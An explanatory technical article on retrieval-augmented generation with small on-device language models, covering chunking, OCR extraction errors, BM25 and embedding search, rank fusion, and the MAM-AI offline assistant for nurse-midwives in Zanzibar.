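# Small language models answering from local documents: how retrieval fails when the material is thin or wrong

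## Answering from local documents with a small model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model to answer questions from a collection of documents. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. All of this can run on a single laptop or phone without a network connection. Models that fit on such a device are small and hold far less factual knowledge than the large ones in data centres, so their answers depend heavily on the passages the search finds. Those passages may lack the answer, contain a mistake, or be out of date.

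A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that its developers adjusted during training until the model predicted a very large body of text well. Training also stores many facts in the parameters, and a model can answer many questions from this parametric knowledge without being given a document. But the knowledge has gaps and stops at a certain date. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the training data cutoff for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, and warns that the models may produce incorrect or outdated statements. The training data also probably doesn't include a firm's cleaning contract or a clinic's own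 protocol.

### What makes a model small, and why people run one

A model's size is its number of parameters, but there is no agreed cutoff for a small model. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found that other authors set the cutoff at 5, 9 or 30 billion parameters, and proposed a separate class of "tiny" models below about 3 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead defines small models as those that can run on consumer hardware, or even on phones and other mobile devices.

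The practical limit is memory, because the parameters have to fit alongside the operating system and other running programs. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB. One with 4 billion takes up about 8 GB, which is all the memory an iPhone 17 has, according to Sood and Savelka. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, which makes the model several times smaller but loses some precision. Google estimates that loading Gemma 4 E4B takes 17.9 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits. In what follows, a small model is one with up to about 8 billion parameters that runs on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card.

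People accept the small size mostly for privacy, cost and the ability to work offline. With a local model, the question and the documents need not go to another company's servers. This can be a legal matter as well as a preference. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, cites European data-protection law, which restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union. The same paper puts the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable commercial ones, at $50 per million output tokens. A local model has no such charge, but it needs a machine to run on. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run their own models, quotes one member who had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another member estimated that it would take six years of running to cover the cost of Apple's M4 hardware.

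Running a model locally also does not guarantee privacy. A July 2026 scan for *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found 32,723 installations of Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, that anyone on the internet could reach. The scan does not show that anyone read the owners' prompts, but it shows how easily a local model can be exposed to the internet. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) adds more ordinary leaks through logs, an unprotected disk, and software that reports usage to its maker.

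The drawback is a weaker model. According to *HARISSA*, small models make their mistakes on complex questions, which need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Retrieval can supply the specialised knowledge, but the model may not use it well.

### One question through the pipeline

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced and named the method, joining a language model of 400 million parameters to 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. The setup on a laptop today is much the same, but with a smaller collection. For example, an office might have a folder of contracts, invoices and memos, and someone there might ask, "How much notice do we have to give to cancel the cleaning contract?"

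The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. It extracts plain text from the PDFs, scans and word-processor files, then splits the text into passages, or chunks, because a whole contract covers too many subjects to retrieve and give to the model as one piece. Cheng and Lai (2026), in *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, built a complete pipeline on a Dell laptop and used passages of 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 500 so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would appear whole in the next. An embedding model, much smaller than the model that writes the answer, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system stores the text, its embedding and a note of its source in a database on the disk. This preparation is slow, but the system repeats it only for documents that change. Ten company filings gave Cheng and Lai 9,324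 passages, which took about an hour and a half to process on the laptop's ordinary processor, nearly all of it spent on embedding. Using the same laptop's neural-network chip cut the time to twelve minutes.

When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it into numbers in the same way. The retriever, the part that ranks passages, compares those numbers with the stored ones and returns the best few passages. Suppose it returns three, and the top one is clause 14 of the contract: "Either party may terminate this agreement on 30 days' written notice." The system then builds a prompt from standing instructions, the three numbered passages, and the question. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the answer, limits how many passages fit.

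The language model, which in this role goes by the name of generator, then writes its reply one token at a time. In simplified form, what it computes at each step is

p(next token | question, passages, reply so far)

that is, the probability of each possible next token given everything in the prompt and whatever it has already written. The instructions also tell it to add the number of the passage it used, so the reply comes out as something like "You must give 30 days' written notice (1)", and the program turns the 1 into a link to the contract. The link is useful, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply and can point to the wrong passage. The formula also has no term for whether the passages are true. They shift the probabilities just as much when they are mistaken.

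### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search is one of two ways the retriever can rank passages. It looks for the question's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It is fast and needs no training, but it matches only spelling. *RAGdb* (Bin Khalid, 2025) gives the standard example that a search for "automobile" misses a document containing only "car". In the office example, the question has "cancel" and the contract has "terminate", so clause 14 matches on "notice" and little else.

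Embedding search compares texts by something close to their meaning. Developers train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the model's parameters so that it produces similar lists of numbers for paired texts and dissimilar lists for unrelated ones. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) designed EmbeddingGemma for phones and laptops. It has 308 million parameters and produces 768 numbers for any text, from a five-word question to a long paragraph.

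The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding p, it is

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squares. The result lies between −1 and 1. With two numbers per text instead of 768, the calculation fits on a line. Let the question be (4, 3), clause 14 be (3, 4), and a memo about the alarm code be (−3, 4). Each has length 5.

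- Question and clause 14: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Question and alarm memo: (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

Clause 14 has the highest score. The score would still be 0.96 if the clause's embedding were (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two lists.

Embeddings often do badly on exact strings such as part numbers, error codes or an invoice number like INV-2024, because these have hardly any meaning to capture. Keyword search handles them well. Many systems, including Cheng and Lai's, run both searches and merge the results.

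A passage can score highly with either method because it is on the right topic, even if it doesn't contain the answer. The notice clause in the office's window-cleaning contract would score almost as well as clause 14 of the right contract, and so would clause 14 of a version that expired last year.

### MAM-AI, an offline assistant for nurse-midwives

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs this whole pipeline on an Android device. The system is intended for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, Tanzania. Nurses there provide midwifery care, often without being trained in it to international standards. The clinical guidelines are long, internet access is intermittent, and mobile data is expensive.

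The collection consists of 87 guideline documents from the World Health Organization (WHO), the British guideline body NICE, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Tanzanian and Zanzibari authorities and others. It is divided into 63,650 passages, each with a header giving the source file, the page and an identifying code. In some passages, one wrong digit could hurt somebody. For example, a passage from page 204 of a WHO document lists when to withhold magnesium sulfate, a drug against the convulsions that can accompany high blood pressure in pregnancy: if the patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflex, or has passed less than 30 ml of urine an hour over the previous four hours.

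A quantized version of EmbeddingGemma embeds the nurse's question. The retriever compares it with every stored passage and puts the top three into the prompt. The generator is Gemma 4 E4B at 4-bit precision, a 3.66 GB file, and Ren limits the context to 4,096 tokens. Ren calls it a 4B model, which is fair if only effective parameters are counted (the E stands for "effective"). Google DeepMind counts 4.5 billion of these, and 8 billion parameters once the model's large lookup tables are included. The device needs at least 6 GB of memory. The system can be installed from a memory card and never needs a connection after that.

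Both models are off the shelf. Ren's own work went into the document collection, the tests and the prompt, which addresses the user as a clinician and asks for first-line treatment before any advice to refer the patient. Under the prompt's rules, the generator should never decline a clinical question. If the retrieved passages are irrelevant, it should state this and then answer from "established medical knowledge instead", meaning its parametric knowledge. Many designers of document assistants would instead want the system to stop when its documents don't cover the question. It is easy to see why a nurse with a bleeding patient and no doctor within reach should get some first-line guidance, but part of the answer may then not be based on any document.

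MAM-AI is a research prototype. A delay in funding stopped a planned study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, so there are no data from real use, and no clinician has checked its answers. It works only in English, although it is meant for a Swahili-speaking setting. Ren tested the retriever and the generator separately, as well as the whole system, which makes it possible to see at which stage an answer went wrong.

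### Four states of the evidence

In the office example, the three passages that reach the generator can be in any of four states. They are supportive if they include clause 14 and the firm really must give 30 days' notice. They are thin, or lack the answer entirely, if the retriever returns the price list, the cleaning rota and the insurance clause, perhaps because clause 14 ranked fourth or because nobody scanned that page. A passage is false if, say, the program that extracted the text from the scan misread 30 as 80. It is out of date if the firm renewed the contract last spring with a 60-day notice period and the folder still holds only the old contract.

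Whatever the state of the retrieved material, the generator can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support one.

| State of the passages | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The generator takes "30 days" from clause 14 | It misreads the clause, or prefers a figure from its training | A false abstention: the answer was there |
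| Thin or absent | Possible from parametric knowledge or by luck, with no passage behind it | It makes up a figure, or borrows one from another clause | The proper response |
| False | Needs a second passage, or parametric knowledge that overrides the mistake | It repeats "80 days" | Safe, but something must first cast doubt on the passage |
| Out of date | Needs the new contract in the prompt as well | It repeats "30 days" | Safe, but something must first show that the contract has expired |

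Some of the odder combinations of retrieval and answer do occur. In one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably with help from what the model had learned in training. Training can supply public facts, but not the terms of the cleaning contract, which was not in any model's training data. *MiniRAG* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false abstention, in which a tenant asks which house rules the landlord mentioned. The landlord had sent a message asking the tenant to keep the noise down late at night and take good care of the property. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, received this material mixed in with a good deal else and replied that it did not have enough information, while a larger model answered from the same input. This single example does not show how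 often false abstentions happen.

The two lower rows show why a faithful answer can be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what its passages support, so checking it means comparing the answer with the passages, not checking whether the passages are true. An answer of "80 days" from the misread scan is perfectly faithful. So is "30 days" from the expired contract, and if the office manager acts on it, the firm will give notice a month too late. Following the citation would help a reader catch only the first error. The scanned page shows the 30 that the software misread, but the old contract is a signed document with clause 14 exactly as quoted.

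A more capable generator would not solve this last problem. The question, the folder and the three retrieved passages are the same before and after the renewal, so the prompt is identical. "30 days" was the right answer in February but is wrong in June. The generator cannot distinguish the two situations unless the system also supplies the new contract, or at least the dates between which the old one applied.

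## Preparing the document collection

A retriever can't find a renewed cleaning contract if nobody has put it in the folder, or if it is a scan that the software failed to read. These faults arise before anyone asks a question, but they later look like mistakes by the retriever or the model.

### Checking what the collection covers

A collection should cover the questions its users will ask. Ren checked MAM-AI's guidelines this way, using test questions from Kenya that nurses had written as case descriptions. A relevant passage can be missing from the three that MAM-AI retrieves because it ranks too low or because the guidelines don't contain it. To distinguish these two faults, Ren ran every question through seven retrievers, including cloud services and plain keyword search, and pooled the top 20 passages from each. A large language model graded the passages from 0 to 6.

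The pool held at least one passage with some useful content (a grade of 3 or more) for 96.5% of the questions, and at least one complete and specific passage (5 or more) for 89.4%. The remaining questions had only partial material (7.1%) or nothing relevant (3.5%).

A retriever only ranks the passages in the collection, so it cannot supply missing ones. If the generator answers from its training instead, no document supports the answer. The only remedy is to add documents. Ren's figures are estimates, because a passage that all seven retrievers ranked below twentieth would count as missing even if it was in the collection, and no clinician checked the grades.

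A document collection can also cover a topic without answering questions about it. The three passages that MAM-AI retrieved for the Kenyan questions scored an average of only 2.13 out of 6. Ren found that the passages were often on the right subject but lacked detail a nurse could act on.

### Getting the text out of the files

A PDF exported from a word processor contains its text as characters, which a program can usually copy out with few mistakes. A scan is a picture of a page, so extracting its text requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies characters in images. The usual measure of error is the character error rate, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. *RaV-IDP* (2026), a paper on document processing, gives an average rate of 0.517 for 100 degraded scans of forms,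 or about one correction for every two characters. For 25 research papers in ordinary PDF form, the average was 0.048 and the median 0.006, so most regions of text were almost perfect and a few had many errors.

Transcription errors harm keyword search because a misspelt word no longer matches the search term. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) found that better transcription alone closed most of a performance gap that earlier work had blamed on keyword search itself.

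But a low error rate doesn't guarantee usable text. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out a delivery period of 90 days and a daily penalty of $5,000, leaving 60 days and $2,000 in force. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough lines. The extracted clause therefore contained both periods and both penalties, and the language model attributed the confusion to "drafting errors".

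The same team measured the effect of extraction on 570 business documents that people had carefully transcribed. They ran ten OCR systems on the files and kept the splitter, retriever and generator the same, so that differences in the answers came from the text. On average, 89.8% of answers were right with the human transcriptions and 73.5% with OCR text. The first figure appears as 100% elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The generator was GPT-5, a large commercial model, and a small model will probably be worse at guessing what a damaged passage meant.

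The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Pages with watermarks and pages with meaningful formatting had similar OCR accuracy, 80.5% and 82.9%, but the system answered 90.2% of questions correctly on the watermarked pages and only 52.8% on the formatted ones. When a watermark spoils some characters, the surrounding words help the model fill them in. But when OCR loses the line through a crossed-out "ninety", the surrounding words don't show that it was crossed out. The test exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the team wrote the questions for the formatted pages specifically about underlining, bold type and similar features.

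Tables are another weak point. Suppose the office's cleaning company has this price list:

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | £40 | £55 |
| Windows | | £85 |

A cleaning company's price table might have columns for weekdays and weekends, with the weekday cell for windows left empty because the company doesn't offer that service on weekdays. A simple extractor drops the empty cell and turns the table into "Weekday Weekend Offices £40 £55 Windows £85". A model that looks for the weekday price of window cleaning will then probably find £85. An extractor that keeps rows and columns, for example as Markdown or HTML, avoids this. In tests by Sun and colleagues, changing only the OCR system raised the share of right answers on tables that ran across two pages from 25.7% to 74.6%.

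Page headers and footers can interrupt a sentence that runs onto the next page, as in "Either party may terminate Confidential Page 6 of 11 on 30 days' written notice". They also repeat the same words across many passages, which makes the passages harder to tell apart in a search. For their careful transcriptions, Sun and colleagues removed headers and footers unless they held real information, such as the source of some data. Columns also need checking, because software that reads straight across a two-column page interleaves two unrelated texts.

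Sometimes a file fails to be indexed and nobody notices. Open WebUI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a help page for a program for chatting with local models, warns that rebuilding the index can end with a success message even though some files failed. The failures appear only in the server log.

### Splitting at a fixed size or at headings

The simplest way to split text is to cut it after a fixed number of characters, as Cheng and Lai did. Hardware can limit that number. They used 1,000 characters because their laptop's neural-network chip could handle only a limited context, and would have used 2,500 on its ordinary processor.

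The alternative is to split the document at its own headings and begin each passage with the headings it falls under. Ren did this for MAM-AI. The text of the passage on when to withhold magnesium sulfate refers only to "the drug", so without the heading, the passage would not identify the drug.

Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, compared splitting at headings with fixed-size splitting on 60 documents from a gas company, using 60 questions and human graders. Splitting at headings had the higher mean reciprocal rank (MRR), 0.644 against 0.575. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first useful passage, so a system that always ranks a useful passage first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Fixed-size splitting had the higher F1 for the top five passages, 0.183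 against 0.152. F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that are useful with the share of useful passages retrieved.

The comparison doesn't control for passage length, a common flaw in this literature. Splitting at headings produced 911 passages and fixed-size splitting 4,014, so a heading passage was roughly three times as long, and a longer passage is more likely to contain the answer. The flaw is worse in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026), which tested 36 methods. Groups of paragraphs scored about 0.459 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1, and fixed-size character passages scored less than 0.244, but those fixed-size passages were only 100 characters long, less than two lines of print.

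Yang (2026), in *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, split a company's knowledge base at headings, merged similar neighbouring paragraphs and prefixed each chunk with its chain of headings. Over 1,600 questions, this method had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.463, compared with 0.374 for an older method that split at blank lines and changes of topic. Language models did the grading, and Yang did not test the three steps separately. The collection lacked answers to about half of the questions. On 563 questions that it could answer, the new method scored 0.925, so much of the shortfall from a perfect score came from missing material rather than from how the documents were split.

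*Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against elaborate splitting methods. With fixed-size passages, a relevant passage appeared in the top five results for 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 89.4% for the best method tested. Fixed-size splitting took less than a second per collection. A method in which a language model chose where to split exceeded a 48-hour limit on seven of eleven collections, using data-centre hardware. The study did not test splitting at headings, which takes almost as little computation as fixed-size splitting.

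Splitting at headings is a sensible default for documents with reliable headings, mainly because it takes little effort and the headings above each passage supply missing context. The measured gain in retrieval is modest and partly due to passage length. Other documents can be split into fixed-size passages, preferably at the ends of paragraphs. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that combines the two methods. The system keeps each article of a law as one passage unless the article exceeds 2,000 characters, and cuts continuous prose every 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200.

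### A rule cut off from its exception

Retrieval scores can miss the most dangerous kind of bad split, which divides an answer between passages. Śmigielski and colleagues, for instance, counted a passage as relevant if it overlapped the answer at all, so retrieving only half the answer was scored as a success.

*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) reports a case involving section 112 of the German Civil Code, which concerns minors who run a business with the approval of their legal representative and the family court. The section's first sentence lets them enter into any contract that the business entails. The second excludes transactions for which the representative would need the court's approval. A language model choosing where to divide the text separated these two sentences, and the exception ended up in a passage mostly about employment.

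Suppose a parent asks, "My daughter is 16 and runs an online shop with the court's permission. Can she take out a business loan?" Suppose also that such loans need the court's approval.

1. The first passage is about minors, businesses and contracts, so it ranks near the top.
2. The exception mentions neither minors nor businesses, and most of the text around it is about jobs. Its passage could easily fall outside the top three.
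3. The generator sees a rule giving the daughter unlimited capacity to make contracts for her business. It answers yes and cites section 112.

An answer can cite a passage correctly and represent it faithfully but still be wrong because the search missed an exception to the rule in that passage. Exceptions tend to be missed because they usually refer back to a rule without repeating its words, so a search has little to match.

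An overlap between passages helps only if the exception falls inside it. Splitting the text at the law's divisions would have kept the rule and exception together in section 112, but not in section 122, where the rule is in subsection 1 and the exception in subsection 2. Prior and colleagues searched small pieces and then returned the whole section each piece came from, so a rule and its exception stay together. In their tests on 525 questions, searching by section or subsection found the right sections most often, ahead of the more complex methods.

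Another solution is to store links between related passages. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Bangladesh Labour Act that gives every proviso (a clause limiting a rule) its own passage and a link to that rule. When a search finds the rule, the system can follow the link and fetch the proviso, however low it ranked. This depends on the regular numbering of a statute, which few office memos have. For memos without it, returning the whole section is easier.

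### What to leave out

Some passages resemble many questions but don't answer any of them. MAM-AI's collection includes midwifery textbooks, and one of its passages is a student exercise on severe vomiting in pregnancy that tells the reader to find out "what the treatment is". Ren found this passage among the top three results for a question about that treatment, one of two questions that differed only in wording. The passage closely resembles the question because it is itself a question, and it took up a third of the space for evidence.

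An office folder has its own equivalents, such as training quizzes, blank forms, tables of contents and unsigned drafts. Duplicates also do harm, since two copies of the price list can fill two of the three places in the search results. Engineering drawings, by contrast, hold real information, but text extraction loses most of it. On piping diagrams, the best method Taiwo and Yusoff tested reached an MRR of only 0.106. Leaving such files out and telling users is better than letting them think the system has read them.

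### Passages that contradict each other

Even a collection of respected sources can disagree with itself. While examining answers that seemed unfaithful to their passages, Ren found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting guidance on the same question, and checked each against the original documents. Three of them are:

| Question | One source | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| When should a woman who vomits after taking certain emergency contraceptive pills repeat the dose? | If she vomits within 3 hours (Hesperian, a publisher of health guides) | If she vomits within 2 hours (WHO) |
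| When does active labour start? | At 4 cm dilatation (a WHO training module) | At 5 cm (the WHO labour guide) |
| When is the third stage of labour, the delivery of the placenta, taking too long? | After one hour (a WHO training module) | After 30 minutes with active management, or 60 without (NICE) |

Sixteen is a minimum, because Ren found these cases while looking for something else and would have missed any contradiction that didn't lead to a suspicious answer. Clinicians would have to judge whether the differences matter to patients.

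The software can't settle such conflicts by itself. If both passages reach the prompt, an answer that follows one contradicts the other. The owner of the collection can delete a source, rank local protocols above international ones, or have the system show both passages with their origins. Ren leaves the choice open. If one document has replaced another, the collection needs dates and version records.

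### A source record for every passage

Each passage should carry a record of where it came from, attached when the system splits the text, because it is hard to reconstruct later. Following MAM-AI's format, the record for the office's notice clause might be:

Source: cleaning-contract.pdf | Page: 6 | ID: 3e91a07c
Cleaning services agreement > Term and termination > Clause 14

The ID in MAM-AI is a content hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the passage's text. Changing one character of the passage changes the code, but edits elsewhere in the document don't. Citations can therefore use it as a permanent label, and exact duplicates are easy to find because they share a code. Ren also stores a hash of every source file, so anyone can check which edition of a guideline a passage came from. A hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since extraction, so it can't reveal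 an earlier error, such as the OCR software misreading 30 days as 80.

Splitting documents at headings often leaves tiny passages, such as a heading with one line under it. Open WebUI can merge these with the text that follows, but the merged passage keeps only the first piece's source details, so a citation may name the wrong section or page.

### Auditing a few hundred files by hand

One person can check a collection of this size in two or three days.

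1. Compare the list of files in the folder with the list in the index, and read the log for failures. Open any file that produced almost no text, since it is probably a scan.
2. Collect about 60 questions from the people who will use the system, before they look through the documents. Include some whose answers depend on an exception, a table or a recent change.
3. Run each question through both keyword and embedding search, and pool the top ten passages from each. Grade every passage 0 for useless, 1 for partial or 2 for a complete answer, the scale that Taiwo and Yusoff used. That makes at most 1,200 passages, or just under seven hours at 20 seconds each.
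4. For every question without a 2, look for the answer in the original files. If it is there, open the extracted text to see whether the extraction, the splitting or the search lost it. If it isn't, add a document or put the topic on a list of things the system can't answer.
5. Compare about 30 extracted pages with the originals, choosing the risky ones: scans, tables, columns and pages with handwritten changes. Check every number and every "not".
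6. While grading, write down any passage that should never appear and any two that disagree. Give the disagreements to someone with the authority to settle them.
7. Make corrections in the source files. Open WebUI, for one, extracts everything afresh when it rebuilds the index, and overwrites changes that someone has made to the extracted text. Then run the same questions again.

If the collection contains a complete answer to all 60 questions, it may still fail on up to about 5% of the questions users will ask. This is the usual 95% upper limit for a sample with no failures (3 divided by the number of questions), and it holds only if the 60 questions are typical of what users will ask.

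## Retrieving passages and fitting them into the prompt

When the collection contains a complete answer, the retriever still has to include it among the few passages that fit into the prompt. Keyword search and embedding search tend to miss different passages, so many systems run both. The chosen passages share the model's context window with the instructions, the question and the answer, and text that doesn't fit can be cut without an error message.

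### Keyword ranking with BM25

Most keyword search uses a formula called BM25. For each word of the question that occurs in a passage, it adds this amount to the passage's score:

IDF × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length in the collection. The constants are common settings that a developer can change. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

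IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the office's folder has 1,000 passages. The invoice number INV-2024 occurs in one of them, so its IDF is 6.50. The word "contract" occurs in 500, so its IDF is 0.69. A single match on the invoice number therefore outweighs nine matches on words as common as "contract". In a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word raises its contribution to the score by 38%, and further repetition can't raise it above 2.2 times its value for one occurrence. Long passages score lower for the same matches, because a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

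Embedding search usually beats BM25 on standard tests. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists ranking scores out of 100 for BM25 and for BGE-base, a small embedding model. BGE-base scored higher on seven of the nine test collections with scores for both, including one on COVID research (78.1 against 59.5). BM25 scored higher on a collection of arguments about controversial questions (44.2 against 25.7) and on one of news-related tweets (33.1 against 28.9).

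### What a single embedding can miss

An embedding squeezes everything in a passage into one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the length of the list limits which combinations of passages a search can return. If every possible set of k passages out of n is to come out on top for some question, the number of dimensions d (the length of the list) must satisfy

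d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and 2γ is the smallest gap in score between a wanted passage and an unwanted one.

This minimum is low for a local collection. For MAM-AI's 63,650 passages, with sets of three and a γ of 0.1, the formula gives 14 dimensions, and EmbeddingGemma has 768. The true requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions to produce every pair, although the formula gives 4. But they extrapolate that 768 dimensions could still be enough for every pair from about 1.7 million documents.

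Real embedding models do far worse than this. The same team built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions has the form "Who likes X?" and two right answers. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. The test suits BM25 because each question uses the same word as the descriptions that answer it. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms in a small version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3 Embedding, a large embedding model, fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

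Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is rarely the main problem. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible gap in scores grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For sets of three (k = 3), going from n = 10,000 passages to 10 million would less than double the number of dimensions needed.

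Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, left the stored document vectors of 20 datasets unchanged and used the right answers to compute the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that embedding models produced for the same questions rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. So the stored vectors were mostly good enough, and retrieval failed because of how the models turned questions into vectors. Training on LIMIT questions didn't fix the problem, since a 4-billion-parameter embedding model then retrieved perfectly for the training questions but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. A model that keeps a separate vector for every token found 99.8%, though its index takes up more space.

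*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, suggests the opposite. In a manual analysis of 500 failed searches, it attributed 40.2% to too few embedding dimensions. The two results may be compatible, since a product search can have many right answers, and the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of right answers. Among the datasets that Wikum and colleagues tested, the one clear exception had 529 relevant documents for a typical question.

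Questions about an office folder or a clinical guideline usually have one or two relevant passages. The more likely problem there is a LIMIT-style question about one detail among many. If a supplier's information sheet lists forty facts, including that the supplier accepts cheques, the embedding of the whole sheet will barely reflect that detail. A keyword search for "cheque" will find it, and splitting the sheet into smaller passages also helps. Other gaps are harder to foresee from the text. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that ready-made retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, such as certain people or places, although a simple classifier can predict many of them.

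### Combining the two rankings

BM25 scores and cosine similarities can't simply be added, because a BM25 score of 6.5 and a similarity of 0.96 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

RRF(p) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of p)

The sum runs over the lists that contain the passage, and k is a constant, usually 60. Cheng and Lai used this method with k = 60 to merge up to 20 keyword results with up to 30 embedding results.

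Suppose clause 14 of the cleaning contract ranks 5th in both the keyword and embedding results, and the price list ranks 1st in the keyword results but 20th in the embedding results.

- Price list: 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0164 + 0.0125 = 0.0289
- Clause 14: 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0154 + 0.0154 = 0.0308

Clause 14 ranks first because RRF with a large k favours passages that both searches rank fairly high over those that only one search ranks at the top. A smaller k gives more weight to the top positions, so in this example the price list would rank first with any k below about 6.

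Favoring passages that appear in both lists can hurt searches for exact strings. Suppose the passage with INV-2024 comes first in the keyword list but is missing from the embedding list. Its RRF score is 1/61, or 0.0164. With lists as long as Cheng and Lai's, any passage that appears in both scores at least 1/80 + 1/90, or 0.0236. If only three passages go into the prompt and three others appear in both lists, the invoice passage is left out, even if it is the only one that contains the answer.

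Cheng and Lai's system would keep the invoice at this step, because it passes up to 30 of the merged results to a reranker, and the invoice would rank about 21st at worst. A reranker is a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. It is usually more accurate than comparing separate embeddings of the two, but too slow to run on the whole collection. Cheng and Lai's reranker has 278 million parameters, and up to seven passages from its ranking go into the prompt. A system without a reranker can reserve one place for the top keyword result whenever the question contains a code or a number.

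### Seven retrievers on the same guidelines

Ren compared seven retrievers on MAM-AI's collection of guidelines, using 3,185 test questions. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, describes how a language model wrote each question from one passage, and how a larger one graded the retrieved passages from 0 to 6. The grade is

D1 × (D2 + D3 + D4)

D1 is 1 if the passage is about the same clinical problem and 0 if it isn't. The other three terms run from 0 to 2 and measure how much clinical content the passage has, how specific its guidance is, and how much of the text is useful for the question. Three passages on the right topic scored differently for a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid. A footnote with an exact substitute tablet scored 6, a passage on persuading women to keep taking their tablets scored 2, and one on the cost of supplements scored 0.

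Two measures summarise the grades. Precision is the share of a question's three retrieved passages that reach a given grade, averaged over all questions. Hit rate is the share of questions with at least one such passage. If two of the three passages for a question are useful, that question has a precision of 0.67 and counts as a hit.

When passages graded at least 3 counted as useful, EmbeddingGemma had a precision of 0.784, compared with 0.477 for Gecko, the on-device embedding model that MAM-AI used before. On average, 2.4 of the three passages given to the generator were useful, up from 1.4 with Gecko. EmbeddingGemma ranked third of the seven, within about eight points of the best cloud model and ahead of BM25.

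The hit rate was lower for complete and specific passages, those graded 5 or higher. EmbeddingGemma found one for 70.4% of the questions and the best cloud model for 75.3%. With EmbeddingGemma, the generator therefore received no passage with a full answer for roughly three questions in ten, and paying for a cloud service would have reduced that share only slightly. Retrieving more passages or adding documents might reduce it more.

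These results probably overstate how well embedding search works. A question written from a passage tends to share its phrasing, and according to Ren this gives embedding models an artificial advantage over keyword search. The questions are also tidy, and each has its answer in a single passage. The grading seems sound enough for comparing retrievers. A second language model agreed on 59 of 62 sampled passages about whether the grade was at least 3, and on 53 about whether it was at least 5.

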